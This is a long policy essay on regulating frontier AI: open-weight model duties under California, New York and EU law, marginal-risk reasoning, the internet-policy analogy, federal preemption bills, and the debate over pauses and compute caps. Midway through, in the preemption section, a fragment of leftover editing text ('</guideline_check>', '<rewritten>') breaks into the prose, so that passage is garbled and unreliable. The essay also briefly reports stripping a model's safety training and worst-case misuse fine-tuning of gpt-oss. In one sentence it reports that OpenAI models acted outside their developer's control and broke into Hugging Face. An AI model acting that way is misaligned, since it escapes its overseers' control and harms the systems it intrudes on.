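The EU is the only one of these jurisdictions with a specific exemption for open-source developers. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, a developer that publishes its weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, the developer loses the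 exemption if it makes money from the model.

The exemption does not apply to a model with systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. *Recital 104* explains that openness alone does not justify excusing a developer from the Act's duties. Developers of open-weight models above that threshold therefore have the same duties as developers of closed ones. Reducing risk is harder for them, as it would have been under SB 1047, because users can undo many of their safeguards. The European Commission may also ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but if the weights are open, this would remove only the official copy.

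People who modify an existing model have less reason to worry about these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, they may become the model's provider if they use more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost roughly $18 million at the price used above.

| Duty | Where it appears | Effect on open weights |
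|---|---|---|
| Shut down every copy | One reading of SB 1047's first draft | Impossible |
| Keep users from removing safeguards | SB 1047's first draft | Impossible with known methods |
| Rule out dangerous modified versions before training | SB 1047's first draft | Possible only for weaker models |
| Take reasonable care; release nothing that poses an unreasonable risk | SB 1047's final text | Costly; could bar the most capable models |
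| Assess and reduce systemic risk | EU AI Act | Costly |
| Publish a safety framework and model report | SB 53, RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Neutral |
| Report known incidents | SB 53, RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Neutral |
| File a disclosure statement | RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Neutral |

The strong claim that developer duties would end the release of open-weight models is close to true of SB 1047's first draft but overstates the effect of its final text. It is wrong about the American laws that governors have signed since.

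### What people gain from open weights

A startup that builds on a closed model has to pay whatever the developer charges, and the developer can withdraw the model or launch a competing product. The AI Alliance warned that burdens on open-source development would leave startups more dependent on proprietary systems. An open model several months behind the best can still help startups, because it can do most office work and its existence limits what the leading companies can charge. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, who supported SB 1047's aim of making developers more accountable, told Fortune that public or philanthropic organisations might also train models large enough for the bill to cover.

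Independent researchers need open weights for some of their most useful work on safety. With the weights, they can examine a model's parameters, retrain it and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same system. Researchers needed the weights to discover that someone could undo a model's safety training for under $200. A closed developer can give outsiders similar access, but it chooses who gets it.

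Open weights are also good for privacy, because a hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. A more recent argument for them is national influence. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said open models have geostrategic value because they could become global standards in business and academic research. If American companies stopped publishing good models, more of the world's universities and companies would build on Chinese ones.

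Most benefits of openness don't depend on publishing every model's weights. A hospital can summarise its records with a competent model that can't design a pathogen. Pessimists can accept the whole case for openness when a model is harmless, so the disagreement is about how much danger the most capable open models add.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that the right measure is marginal risk, the harm an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models, the internet and other tools:

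marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose 10,000 people attempt a certain kind of cyberattack. 40 would succeed using search engines and closed models, and 43 would succeed if a new open model were released. The open model may have helped all 43, but its marginal risk is the three additional successful attacks. If better defences then stopped five of the 43, the total would fall to 38 even with the model available.

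Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a framework for measuring the marginal risk of open-weight models. Researchers would identify a specific threat, estimate the existing risk and defences, look for evidence of extra harm, assess how easily people could defend against that harm, and state their assumptions. The team applied the framework to earlier studies and found that most had skipped some of the steps. For most kinds of misuse, the evidence was too limited to establish the marginal risk or to show that it was negligible.

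SB 1047 and SB 53 use different baselines for judging a model's risk. SB 1047's first draft counted a capability as hazardous if it made a critical harm significantly easier to cause than it would be without a covered model. The final text excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than covered models. SB 53 excludes information that is available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Under SB 53, a developer therefore can't dismiss a risk because a rival's open model gives the same help, although Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues would count the rival's model as part of the baseline.

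A good reason for California's stricter baseline is that small increases in risk compound. If ten releases each raise attackers' chance of success by 10% over the last, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they multiply the chance by about 2.6. Marginal risk is a sensible way to judge one release, but a law affects many, so legislators should compare the harm with and without all the releases the law would prevent.

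In August 2025, OpenAI published one of the most direct measurements of how dangerous an open-weight model can be made. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues made the company's open-weight model gpt-oss as dangerous as they could by training it to solve biology problems with a web browser and to break into computers in hacking exercises. The resulting model was still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. It did slightly better in biology than existing open-weight models but did not substantially advance what such models could do.

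The comparison with other open models is a more direct measure of marginal risk, because o3 came with the kind of safeguards that users can remove from a downloaded model. The biology result suggests that this release added little risk. But OpenAI was testing its own product, exercises are an imperfect guide to real attacks, and a 2025 result may not hold for stronger models released in 2026. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. With a gap that short, any dangerous capability that closed developers contain with safeguards may soon be available in open models without them.

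### Where the two sides disagree

A closed developer that discovers its model helps people make a weapon can quickly add a filter, but a developer that has published the weights can only warn people. According to Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, Bengio considered SB 1047 "a bare minimum for effective regulation" and argued that open models carry a risk of irreversible harm that terms of service can't remedy. Bengio (2024) added that the bill would encourage safety research. On this view, a duty that deters a company from publishing a dangerous model is working as intended, and a company that can't show its model is safe without safeguards should not publish it.

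This is a reply to the claim that the duty would stop *some* releases, but not to the worry that it would stop harmless ones. Developers would have to guess what a court would call unreasonable, and the more cautious might withhold models that posed no danger. If a vague duty stopped one dangerous release and 30 harmless ones, its value would depend on how much harm the dangerous one would have done and how much people lost by not having the other 30.

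Responding to the August amendments in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, Dean Ball accepted that if models were about to become catastrophically dangerous, something like the amended bill would be among the lightest ways of reducing the harm. But in 2024 he doubted that they were, and he wanted policy to react to known facts. He also wrote that he would change his mind if the evidence changed, and that he was "not wedded to open-source".

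Ball and Bengio both seem willing to restrict a model that would clearly help someone kill thousands of people. They disagree about how likely such models are and what to do when tests are inconclusive. Bengio would make the developer take precautions before releasing the model, because nobody can reverse a release, while Ball would wait for better evidence.

Optimists and pessimists also disagree about how much a law can achieve when developers abroad keep publishing models. If a Chinese model with the same abilities appears three months later, an American duty delays public access to those abilities by only three months. A pessimist might think that is enough time to repair some software, but it is very little time to prepare for a biological attack.

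### What developers released in 2025 and 2026

Nobody can test the prediction about SB 1047 directly because the bill never became law. New York's and Illinois's laws do not start until 2027, so the available evidence concerns the EU's duties for general-purpose models, which began on 2 August 2025, and SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

Developers kept releasing open-weight models after the European duties began. Three days after the duties took effect, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. It had postponed the release to run more safety tests because, Altman said, the company could not take the weights back once they were out. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, which they had designed with the EU's transparency rules in mind. The French company Mistral published the weights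 of Mistral Large 3 that December, though it had kept Mistral Medium 3 closed in May, before the duties applied.

In China, DeepSeek released the open-weight model R1 in January 2025. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that openness attracted talented people and that keeping a model closed gave only a temporary advantage. Moonshot AI released the open-weight models Kimi K2 in July 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, half a year after SB 53 took effect. Alibaba released the weights of most Qwen3 models but kept the largest, Qwen3-Max, closed.

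Meta, by contrast, became less open even though SB 1047 failed. In 2024 Meta's Rob Sherman had warned lawmakers that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Meta published two Llama 4 models in April 2025 but never released the largest, Behemoth. That July, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open. In April 2026 the company launched its next major model, Muse Spark, without publishing the weights. Zuckerberg's stated reason was safety, not legal duties, though Meta also had commercial reasons to stop giving its best work to competitors.

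In the clearest case of law discouraging an open release, Meta withheld image-and-text models from the EU in 2024, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main difficulty was with data protection rules, not a frontier safety law. The licence for Meta's Llama 4 models likewise gives companies and individuals based in the EU no right to use them directly.

This record counts against the prediction that any developer duties would end open release, but it is a weak test of heavier ones, because the frontier rules hardly touched these models. The rule of thumb for training compute gives these figures for the main training run:

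| Open-weight model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Approximate compute | Share of the EU's 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, the basis of R1 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10^24 | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 48% |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 30% |
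| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% |

OpenAI reported using 2.1 million chip-hours for the larger gpt-oss model, or about 3 × 10^24 operations at a typical speed. All six models are therefore below the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and far below the American threshold. Kimi K3 would have needed more than three times K2's compute to reach the European threshold and over thirty times to reach the American one. The European Commission could not fine these developers before August 2026.

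A better test would be an open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations by a company with over $500 million in revenue. From January 2027, New York's law will apply to such a model even if the developer is Chinese, because letting New Yorkers download the weights counts as deploying it there. If the developer failed to publish the required report, the state could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, but it might struggle to collect it from a company with no US assets.

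## Permissionless innovation and the example of 1990s internet policy

Opponents of a licence or a duty of care usually object to what that particular rule would do. Many also hold a more general view, permissionless innovation, that legislators should allow new technology by default when they are unsure whether to restrict it. They often cite the internet, which Washington left largely alone in the 1990s and which American companies came to dominate.

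### Who has to prove what

In *Permissionless Innovation*, Adam Thierer (2014) defines the principle as letting people experiment with new technologies and business models by default, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society. In his view, the law can deal with problems later if they develop. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, which he describes as governments holding an innovation back until its developer proves it harmless.

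Suppose Tallis, the invented company, tests its new model for dangerous abilities and the results are inconclusive. Under Thierer's default, Tallis may release the model, while under the precautionary principle it must wait. If the tests had clearly shown the model to be safe or dangerous, both principles would have led to the same decision. The burden of proof matters only when the evidence is unclear, as it usually is for frontier models.

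The principle is compatible with many kinds of law. Thierer favours enforcing existing rules, especially the common law, under which injured people can sue. Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* also accepts testing, certification and some regulation, as long as those who want a restriction have to justify it. A licence therefore conflicts directly with the principle, but California's SB 53 hardly does, because Tallis can still release its model when it chooses.

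Not everyone accepts Thierer's account of precaution. Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir, whose white paper is the subject of Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, describe precaution as acting before a harm is fully certain. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains a similar principle for serious or irreversible damage. Neither version requires inventors to prove that anything is harmless. Supporters of incident reporting need only this milder principle, so an argument against making inventors prove safety doesn't apply to their position.

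Thierer also states his own standard inconsistently. His definition makes an exception for a compelling case that serious harm will follow, but elsewhere in the book he asks for "clear evidence of actual, not merely hypothetical, harm". Good tests might meet the first standard before a model hurts anyone, but the second, read strictly, can't be met until the harm has happened. Someone who holds the strict version will oppose preventive laws however high the risk is, so their opposition doesn't depend on optimism.

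Manne (2014) writes in *Permissionless innovation does not mean “no contracts required”* that Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, coined the phrase "permissionless innovation" with private barriers in mind rather than government rules. In that older sense, a startup that builds on a closed AI model already needs permission, because the model's developer can cut off its access.

### What Washington did in the 1990s

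Three measures make up most of the history that opponents cite.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) prevents websites and internet providers from being treated as the publishers of what their users post. A year earlier, a New York court had allowed a libel case against the online service Prodigy over a user's post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Congress didn't want the law to punish companies for moderating their sites.

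The Clinton administration's Framework for Global Electronic Commerce (1997) was a policy statement with no legal force. It said that the private sector should lead and that governments should keep any necessary rules minimal, predictable and simple.

The Internet Tax Freedom Act (1998) barred states and cities for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access or taxes that singled out online commerce.

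Congress still passed several laws regulating the internet. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998) made it illegal to break digital locks on copyrighted works, and protected websites from damages over users' infringing uploads only if they removed the material when notified. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA, 1998) required sites to get parents' consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. The Communications Decency Act itself made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online, but the Supreme Court struck down that part in 1997.

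For most of the 1990s, American companies needed a government license to export strong encryption, so Netscape gave foreign customers a version of its browser with 40-bit keys, while Americans could get 128-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1997 a graduate student broke a 40-bit message in three and a half hours. The government relaxed most of the controls in 2000, but in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weak export-grade encryption. This is one of the better historical arguments for Thierer's principle, because officials required permission for security reasons, set a numerical limit that faster computers soon made obsolete, and left users less secure.

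### Did light rules produce the American lead?

As an argument about AI, the history runs like this:

1. Light rules caused American companies to lead the internet.
2. AI resembles the early internet in the ways that made light rules work.
3. So light rules will keep American companies ahead in AI.

The Manhattan Institute, a free-market policy group, explicitly credits the internet's rapid innovation to deliberate policy choices rather than chance. Thierer bases his argument partly on the restrictions that came before. Until 1989 the government barred commercial use of the internet, and a 1982 MIT handbook warned students that using the internet's predecessor for profit was illegal. After the network opened to business in the early 1990s, online shops, search engines and much else quickly followed.

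That shows how much a ban can prevent, but it's weak evidence about lighter rules. It also leaves out the World Wide Web, which happened to spread in the same few years and without which commerce would have grown much more slowly. The Web came from CERN, a publicly funded physics laboratory in Europe.

The evidence about liability is better. The law professor Anupam Chander argued in *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014) that American companies could build sites around users' posts because Section 230 and copyright law protected them from lawsuits that European and Asian companies had to fear. The economist Josh Lerner studied a 2008 American court ruling that reduced the copyright risk of storing customers' recordings remotely. He compared the United States with Europe and estimated in 2011 that the ruling had brought American cloud computing companies at least $700 million in extra venture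 capital over two and a half years.

But the American lead began too early for the 1990s laws to explain all of it. Amazon, Yahoo, eBay and Netscape all existed before Section 230 became law in February 1996. American companies also had investors who would buy shares in businesses that had never made a profit, and they benefited from federal spending. The Defense Department had paid for the internet's predecessor, the National Science Foundation for the network that followed, and the programmers who wrote Mosaic, the first widely popular browser, worked at a federally funded centre in Illinois. A new American site could also reach some 270 million people who mostly shared a language, a currency and a legal system, while a French site had to deal with other languages, currencies and legal systems to reach most Europeans.

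China complicates the claim that light rules caused American internet companies to succeed. It has required commercial websites to hold licences since 2000 and censors them heavily, yet Alibaba and Tencent became two of the world's largest internet companies. They had an enormous home market with little American competition, which supports the view that market size explains success. Light rules probably helped American companies, particularly those that published other people's posts, but nobody has separated the effect of the rules from that of money, research and customers.

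### How far AI resembles the early internet

Section 230, the liability protection with the best evidence behind it, may not carry over to AI. It protects a site from responsibility for what other people write, whereas a chatbot composes its own answers. The law's sponsors, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, have both said it wasn't meant to cover chatbots. Congress would have to pass a new law to give AI developers the protection websites received in 1996.

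Section 230 also went further than permissionless innovation does. Thierer's principle lets people experiment first and leaves the courts to deal with any harm afterward, but Section 230 blocked many of the lawsuits over such harm. An opponent of AI regulation who cites Section 230 as a model has to explain what would deal with harms instead.

In the 1990s, a student could start a website for very little money. Thousands of sites failed, and the failures mostly hurt their investors. Training a model with 10^26 operations costs about $140 million by the estimate used above, and only a few companies do it. People who build products on existing models are more like the web's founders, and the state frontier laws place no duties on them. The analogy is therefore a good argument against licensing every AI product, but a much weaker one against disclosure rules for the largest laboratories.

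Speed matters because Thierer expects much of the protection to come from people learning to cope, developing new norms and putting pressure on companies. Parents had years to get used to the web before their children had it on their phones. If the cost of a given AI ability falls sixfold a year, thousands of organisations could have an ability in two or three years that only a few laboratories have today. People can adapt to a new kind of fraud in that time, but building a country's defences against new pathogens would take longer.

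The most important difference between AI and the early internet is how much harm each could do. In one of the early internet's worst accidents, a student released a worm in 1988 that disabled perhaps a tenth of all connected computers for a few days, and the damage was repairable. Dealing with problems after they occur works when the damage can be repaired. Optimists can answer that catastrophic AI harms are too unlikely to undermine the comparison. That may be right, but the internet's history isn't evidence for it, so the analogy depends on a low estimate of risk that needs other support.

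### What the internet policy left behind

Some critics would reject the argument even if AI were just like the internet, because they think 1990s internet policy turned out badly. In *The Internet Will Not Break* (2017), Danielle Citron and Benjamin Wittes argued that courts had stretched Section 230 to protect sites that knowingly encouraged abuse, leaving many victims with nobody they could usefully sue. They wanted to limit the protection to sites that took reasonable steps against unlawful use, a requirement close to the duty of care in SB 1047. Matthew Crain, in *Profit over Privacy* (2021), traced today's tracking-based advertising to the Clinton administration's decision to leave online privacy largely to industry.

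The same laws made possible useful services such as Wikipedia and customer review sites, which would be hard to run if every contribution could lead to a libel case. When Congress made an exception to Section 230 for sex trafficking in 2018, Craigslist closed its personal ads rather than risk a lawsuit, which suggests that companies respond to liability by withdrawing harmless services too.

But it took Congress 22 years to make that exception, and it still hasn't passed a general privacy law. By the time the harms were obvious, some of the richest companies in the world had a business reason to oppose changes. People who propose waiting to deal with AI's problems need a reason to expect Congress to act faster this time.

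### From a moratorium to a federal bill

In July 2026 a Chinese model topped a benchmark, and David Sacks responded by appealing to permissionless innovation. The model's success doesn't easily support that appeal, because China requires more prior approval than the United States. Since 2023 it has required companies that offer chatbots to its public to register them and pass a security assessment, largely to control political content. SB 53, the only state frontier law then in force in the United States, can't delay a release. The closest thing to an American permission requirement that summer was the administration's own review of new models. According to Dean Ball, that review had led the administration to revoke public access to Anthropic's Fable in June.

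Sacks and his allies have put most of their effort into preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. Supporters tried again that winter with the annual defence bill. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that they gave up after a bipartisan coalition that included state lawmakers, parents and unions objected. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said both sides were "kind of dug in".

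President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, directed the Commerce Department to identify the laws it found onerous, and put some states' broadband funding at risk. But an executive order can't repeal a state's statute. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

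By 2026 the bills had started to include federal duties in exchange for preempting state rules. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who had led the Senate's vote against the moratorium, proposed such a bill. According to a summary from her office, it would require safety protocols for large frontier developers and regular reports to the Department of Homeland Security, and would preempt state rules on managing catastrophic risk.

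The House draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, set out the trade in more detail. Its main sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office says the act would displace state laws aimed specifically at developing AI models, but not laws about using them, general laws or people's right to sue under the common law. The preemption would end after three years. In return, large developers would have federal duties much like those in SB 53 and would have to hire federally licensed organisations to judge whether their precautions were adequate. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for the federal testing centre CAISI, which now receives $15 million.

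Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) divides the state laws the draft would affect into two groups. The draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois by putting similar duties into national law. It would remove a California law that requires AI developers of every size to summarise their training data, and replace part of another, on marking AI-generated images and sound, with voluntary standards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft's text does not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it.

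On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) describes it as drawn from the June draft. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office (2026), the bill would preempt state law on only three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. California's law on training data would therefore probably survive.

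| Proposal | State laws displaced | Federal duties in exchange |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, 2025 | Most laws regulating AI, for ten years | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws aimed at model development, for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, licensed assessors |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Laws on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | Similar duties in tiers by company size, plus emergency suspension of a model |
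| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | Duty of care, plus a power to block unsafe models |

The last row is the draft that Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar were negotiating, as Stan reported it.

None of these proposals has become law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged that Congress had essentially no chance of acting before the midterm elections. Democrats then won both chambers, according to News From The States' *Democrats, industry groups press for immigration changes post-midterms* (2026). Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text still to come. Any bills that Congress hasn't passed when the new members take office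 in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### One rule in place of fifty, or none

Preemption is a form of permissionless innovation only when Congress puts nothing in place of the laws it removes. The 2025 moratorium fits that description because it would have removed developers' state duties without adding federal ones. The FRONTIER Act does not fit, because it would require the largest developers to have an outside organisation assess whether each model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is more than any state law now requires. The June draft would replace some state duties with federal ones and remove others without replacement.

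Congress used both kinds of preemption in a single spending law in October 1998. The Internet Tax Freedom Act, one part of that law, barred certain state internet taxes without imposing a federal tax in their place. COPPA, another part, set a national duty, overrode inconsistent state rules and let state attorneys general help enforce it. Trahan's office names COPPA as a model for the June draft. People who cite the 1990s in favour of preemption therefore have to specify which kind they mean.

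The FRONTIER Act does follow Thierer on the burden of proof. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but only by temporary orders of 45 or 90 days. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and no federal official could restrict a model on those grounds in any other way. A developer in Anthropic's position in June would have had a published standard and a judge to appeal to. Someone who cares mainly about permission could reasonably prefer this law to no law.

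Pessimists object that states could not step in if the federal rule proved too weak. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft turned a floor on state legislation into a "federal ceiling", and that states had been the backstop on technology while Congress stalled. The three-year limit partly addresses this objection, since states could legislate again once it expired. But Congress could extend it, as it repeatedly did with the three-year tax moratorium of 1998 before making that permanent in 2016.

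text's absence of one, so none needs fixing.
- The last sentence adds a distinct point about future state laws, so it stays.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act say that uniform standards would avoid a patchwork of state regulations, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). So far the patchwork for frontier models consists of three states' laws, which have nearly the same text and differ at worst on details such as whether a company has 15 days or 72 hours to report an incident. The sponsors' case is stronger for the future, when more states may pass conflicting laws.

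Letting states set different AI rules is also a kind of trial and error, which Thierer values in inventors. CSIS describes the states as laboratories trying out various approaches to AI legislation. But a developer can't train a separate model for each state, so a California law affects people in Texas who never voted for it. A rule about how a local hospital uses a model mostly affects people in that state, and both House bills would leave such rules to the states.

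## Objections to pauses, compute caps and slowdowns

A pause or compute cap would limit how large a model developers may train, and it would apply equally to careful and careless developers. None of the bills Congress considered in 2026 would set such a limit. Opposition to these limits extends well beyond the optimists. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, for example, opposes a pause even though he thinks AI could soon do catastrophic damage.

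### Two public statements and four draft treaties

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked every laboratory to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to agree on safety protocols, and other AI research could continue. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but no major laboratory announced a pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little.

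In October 2025 the same institute gathered signatures for a much shorter statement. Its signatories, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, want to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported doing so. The statement sets no compute limit, so a developer could comply while training ever larger models, as long as none turned out to be superintelligent. No existing test can determine that before training.

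Treaty drafts are more precise. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that four specify a compute cap. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose the lowest cap. Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, would allow much larger models but require licences for models well below their caps. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines chip registries, checks on customers and limits built into the chips.

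| Draft | Nobody may train above | Lighter controls start at |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None specified |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) |

The lowest cap, 10^24 operations, is a twentieth of the compute that OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4, and the highest is fifty times GPT-4's compute. Under the lowest cap, the Swiss universities behind Apertus could not have trained the larger version of their open model. Miotti and colleagues would also limit a computing cluster to 10^19 operations a second. At that speed, a training run would take more than three years to reach their cap.

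### Did the 2023 letter name the wrong harms?

Narayanan and Kapoor responded to the letter within days, in an essay that called its dangers "sci-fi". They contrasted each of the letter's fears with a present problem. They were more concerned about people trusting chatbots' mistakes than about floods of propaganda. They expected companies to gain power over workers and exploit artists, rather than machines to take every job. They also thought security holes in AI products deserved more attention than a loss of control over civilisation.

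The letter also asked governments for liability rules, audits and ways to mark AI-generated content, which deal with some present harms. But a halt to training would do nothing about a chatbot already on sale, so Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the main demand wouldn't address most of the problems they cared about.

Their distinction between security holes and loss of control now looks weaker. OpenAI's models were acting outside their developer's control when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and they got in by exploiting security weaknesses.

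### Whether safety research can wait for the models

Nora Belrose wrote the fullest optimist case against a pause, "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire", in September 2023. She argued that a pause would raise the risk of catastrophe because safety researchers would have only weak models to study, progress would jump when the pause ended, and research would continue in secret or move to countries with looser rules.

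For the first of these, she pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Researchers trying to align AI, or make it act as people intend, had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran small experiments, and she thought this work achieved little.

She judged the small experiments too harshly. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's judgements of their behaviour. Developers later used the same method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to turn language models into useful assistants. Still, nobody could have learned from a simulated robot how a language model deceives people or gets around a restriction, so the objection was a serious one in 2023.

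Belrose's argument is weaker against a pause that begins now. Researchers would have time to study the models of 2026, which are far more capable than GPT-4, before stronger ones arrived. The argument would still apply if the worst problems appeared only in those stronger models.

### The overhang argument in numbers

Chip makers would keep improving chips during a pause on training, and researchers would keep finding better methods. Belrose expected laboratories to use all these improvements at once when the pause ended. People call the unused potential an "overhang". The fear is that a sudden jump would leave no chance to learn from the models in between.

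To see how large the jump might be, let effective compute mean training compute adjusted for better methods, and suppose that the effective compute behind the best model normally grows by a factor of g each year. After two ordinary years it has grown by g². Now suppose governments forbid larger training runs for two years. The best model stands still, but the chips and methods available for training it improve by a factor of h each year, so developers can jump by h² when the ban ends. With g set at 10, an invented figure, the results are:

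| Yearly improvement during the stop (h) | Jump at the end | Normal growth in the jump | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (nothing slows) | 100-fold | 2 years | None |
| 5 | 25-fold | 1.4 years | 0.6 years |
| 3 | 9-fold | 0.95 years | 1.05 years |
| 1 (everything stops) | None | None | 2 years |

The last two columns always add up to two years, because any part of the stop that doesn't come back as a jump remains as a delay. If h is below about 3.2 (the square root of 10), the jump is smaller than one ordinary year's growth.

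A big jump still isn't necessarily worse than steady growth. Suppose each tenfold step carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, so that two steady years carry about 2%. If a hundredfold jump carries 3%, the pause has made the world less safe. If two years of safety research halve that to 1.5%, the pause was worth having, at least on this measure. For the jump to be worse, four assumptions have to hold:

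- chips and methods improve almost as quickly as usual during the stop;
- developers use the whole improvement at once;
- one large step is more dangerous than the smaller steps that add up to it;
- safety research during the stop doesn't make up the difference.

The third assumption is reasonable, and many pessimists share it. The first is doubtful, because companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for bigger models, and many new methods can be shown to work only in large experiments. In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts looked for other technologies that had jumped back to their old trend after an interruption and found none. That is mild evidence, since few technologies have stopped advancing while a separate industry kept improving their main input.

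Governments could also avoid a sudden jump by raising the limit in stages. But they would have to hold developers back just when developers were best equipped to race ahead, and if a treaty collapsed, developers could use the whole overhang at once.

A stricter pause avoids the jump by slowing progress in chips and methods too. Scher and colleagues would restrict some AI research as well as training. This brings h closer to 1 but requires much more control over what companies and scientists do. Supporters of a pause must therefore choose between a light one that leaves an overhang and a strict one that is harder to enforce and justify.

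### Rivals, inspectors and a shrinking cap

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, opposed the six-month pause in 2023 because he thought it would simply benefit China. President Trump still makes this argument. In September 2026 he said that only China was happy about the campaign against AI, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Anthropic shares the premise, but not Trump's view of the risk. In its account of two possible futures for 2028, the company argues that democracies must lead in AI and should protect their large advantage in computing power.

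The objection is strong against a long pause that only one country observes. Amodei puts the American laboratories' lead over China at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. A six-week American pause would use up part of that lead, but a two-year pause would use up all of it and might not make anyone safer.

This objection is weaker against a treaty that includes China, although such a treaty may be out of reach. Martindale (2026) reports in *AI leaders clash over safety fears* that Chinese authorities dismissed the latest warnings as fearmongering. But Amodei, in his November essay, credits the White House with steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Reporting incidents is much easier to agree on than stopping training, but these steps suggest that the two governments see some shared danger.

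Any treaty would also need inspectors. Matthew Barnett argued in "The possibility of an indefinite AI pause" (2023) that a lasting worldwide pause would probably require something like a world government, because the forbidden training would get easier every year. Proponents reply that inspectors would watch chips rather than people. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that governments could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored building, because only a handful of companies make the most advanced AI chips and the equipment and memory those chips require. Their analysis does not cover consumer hardware.

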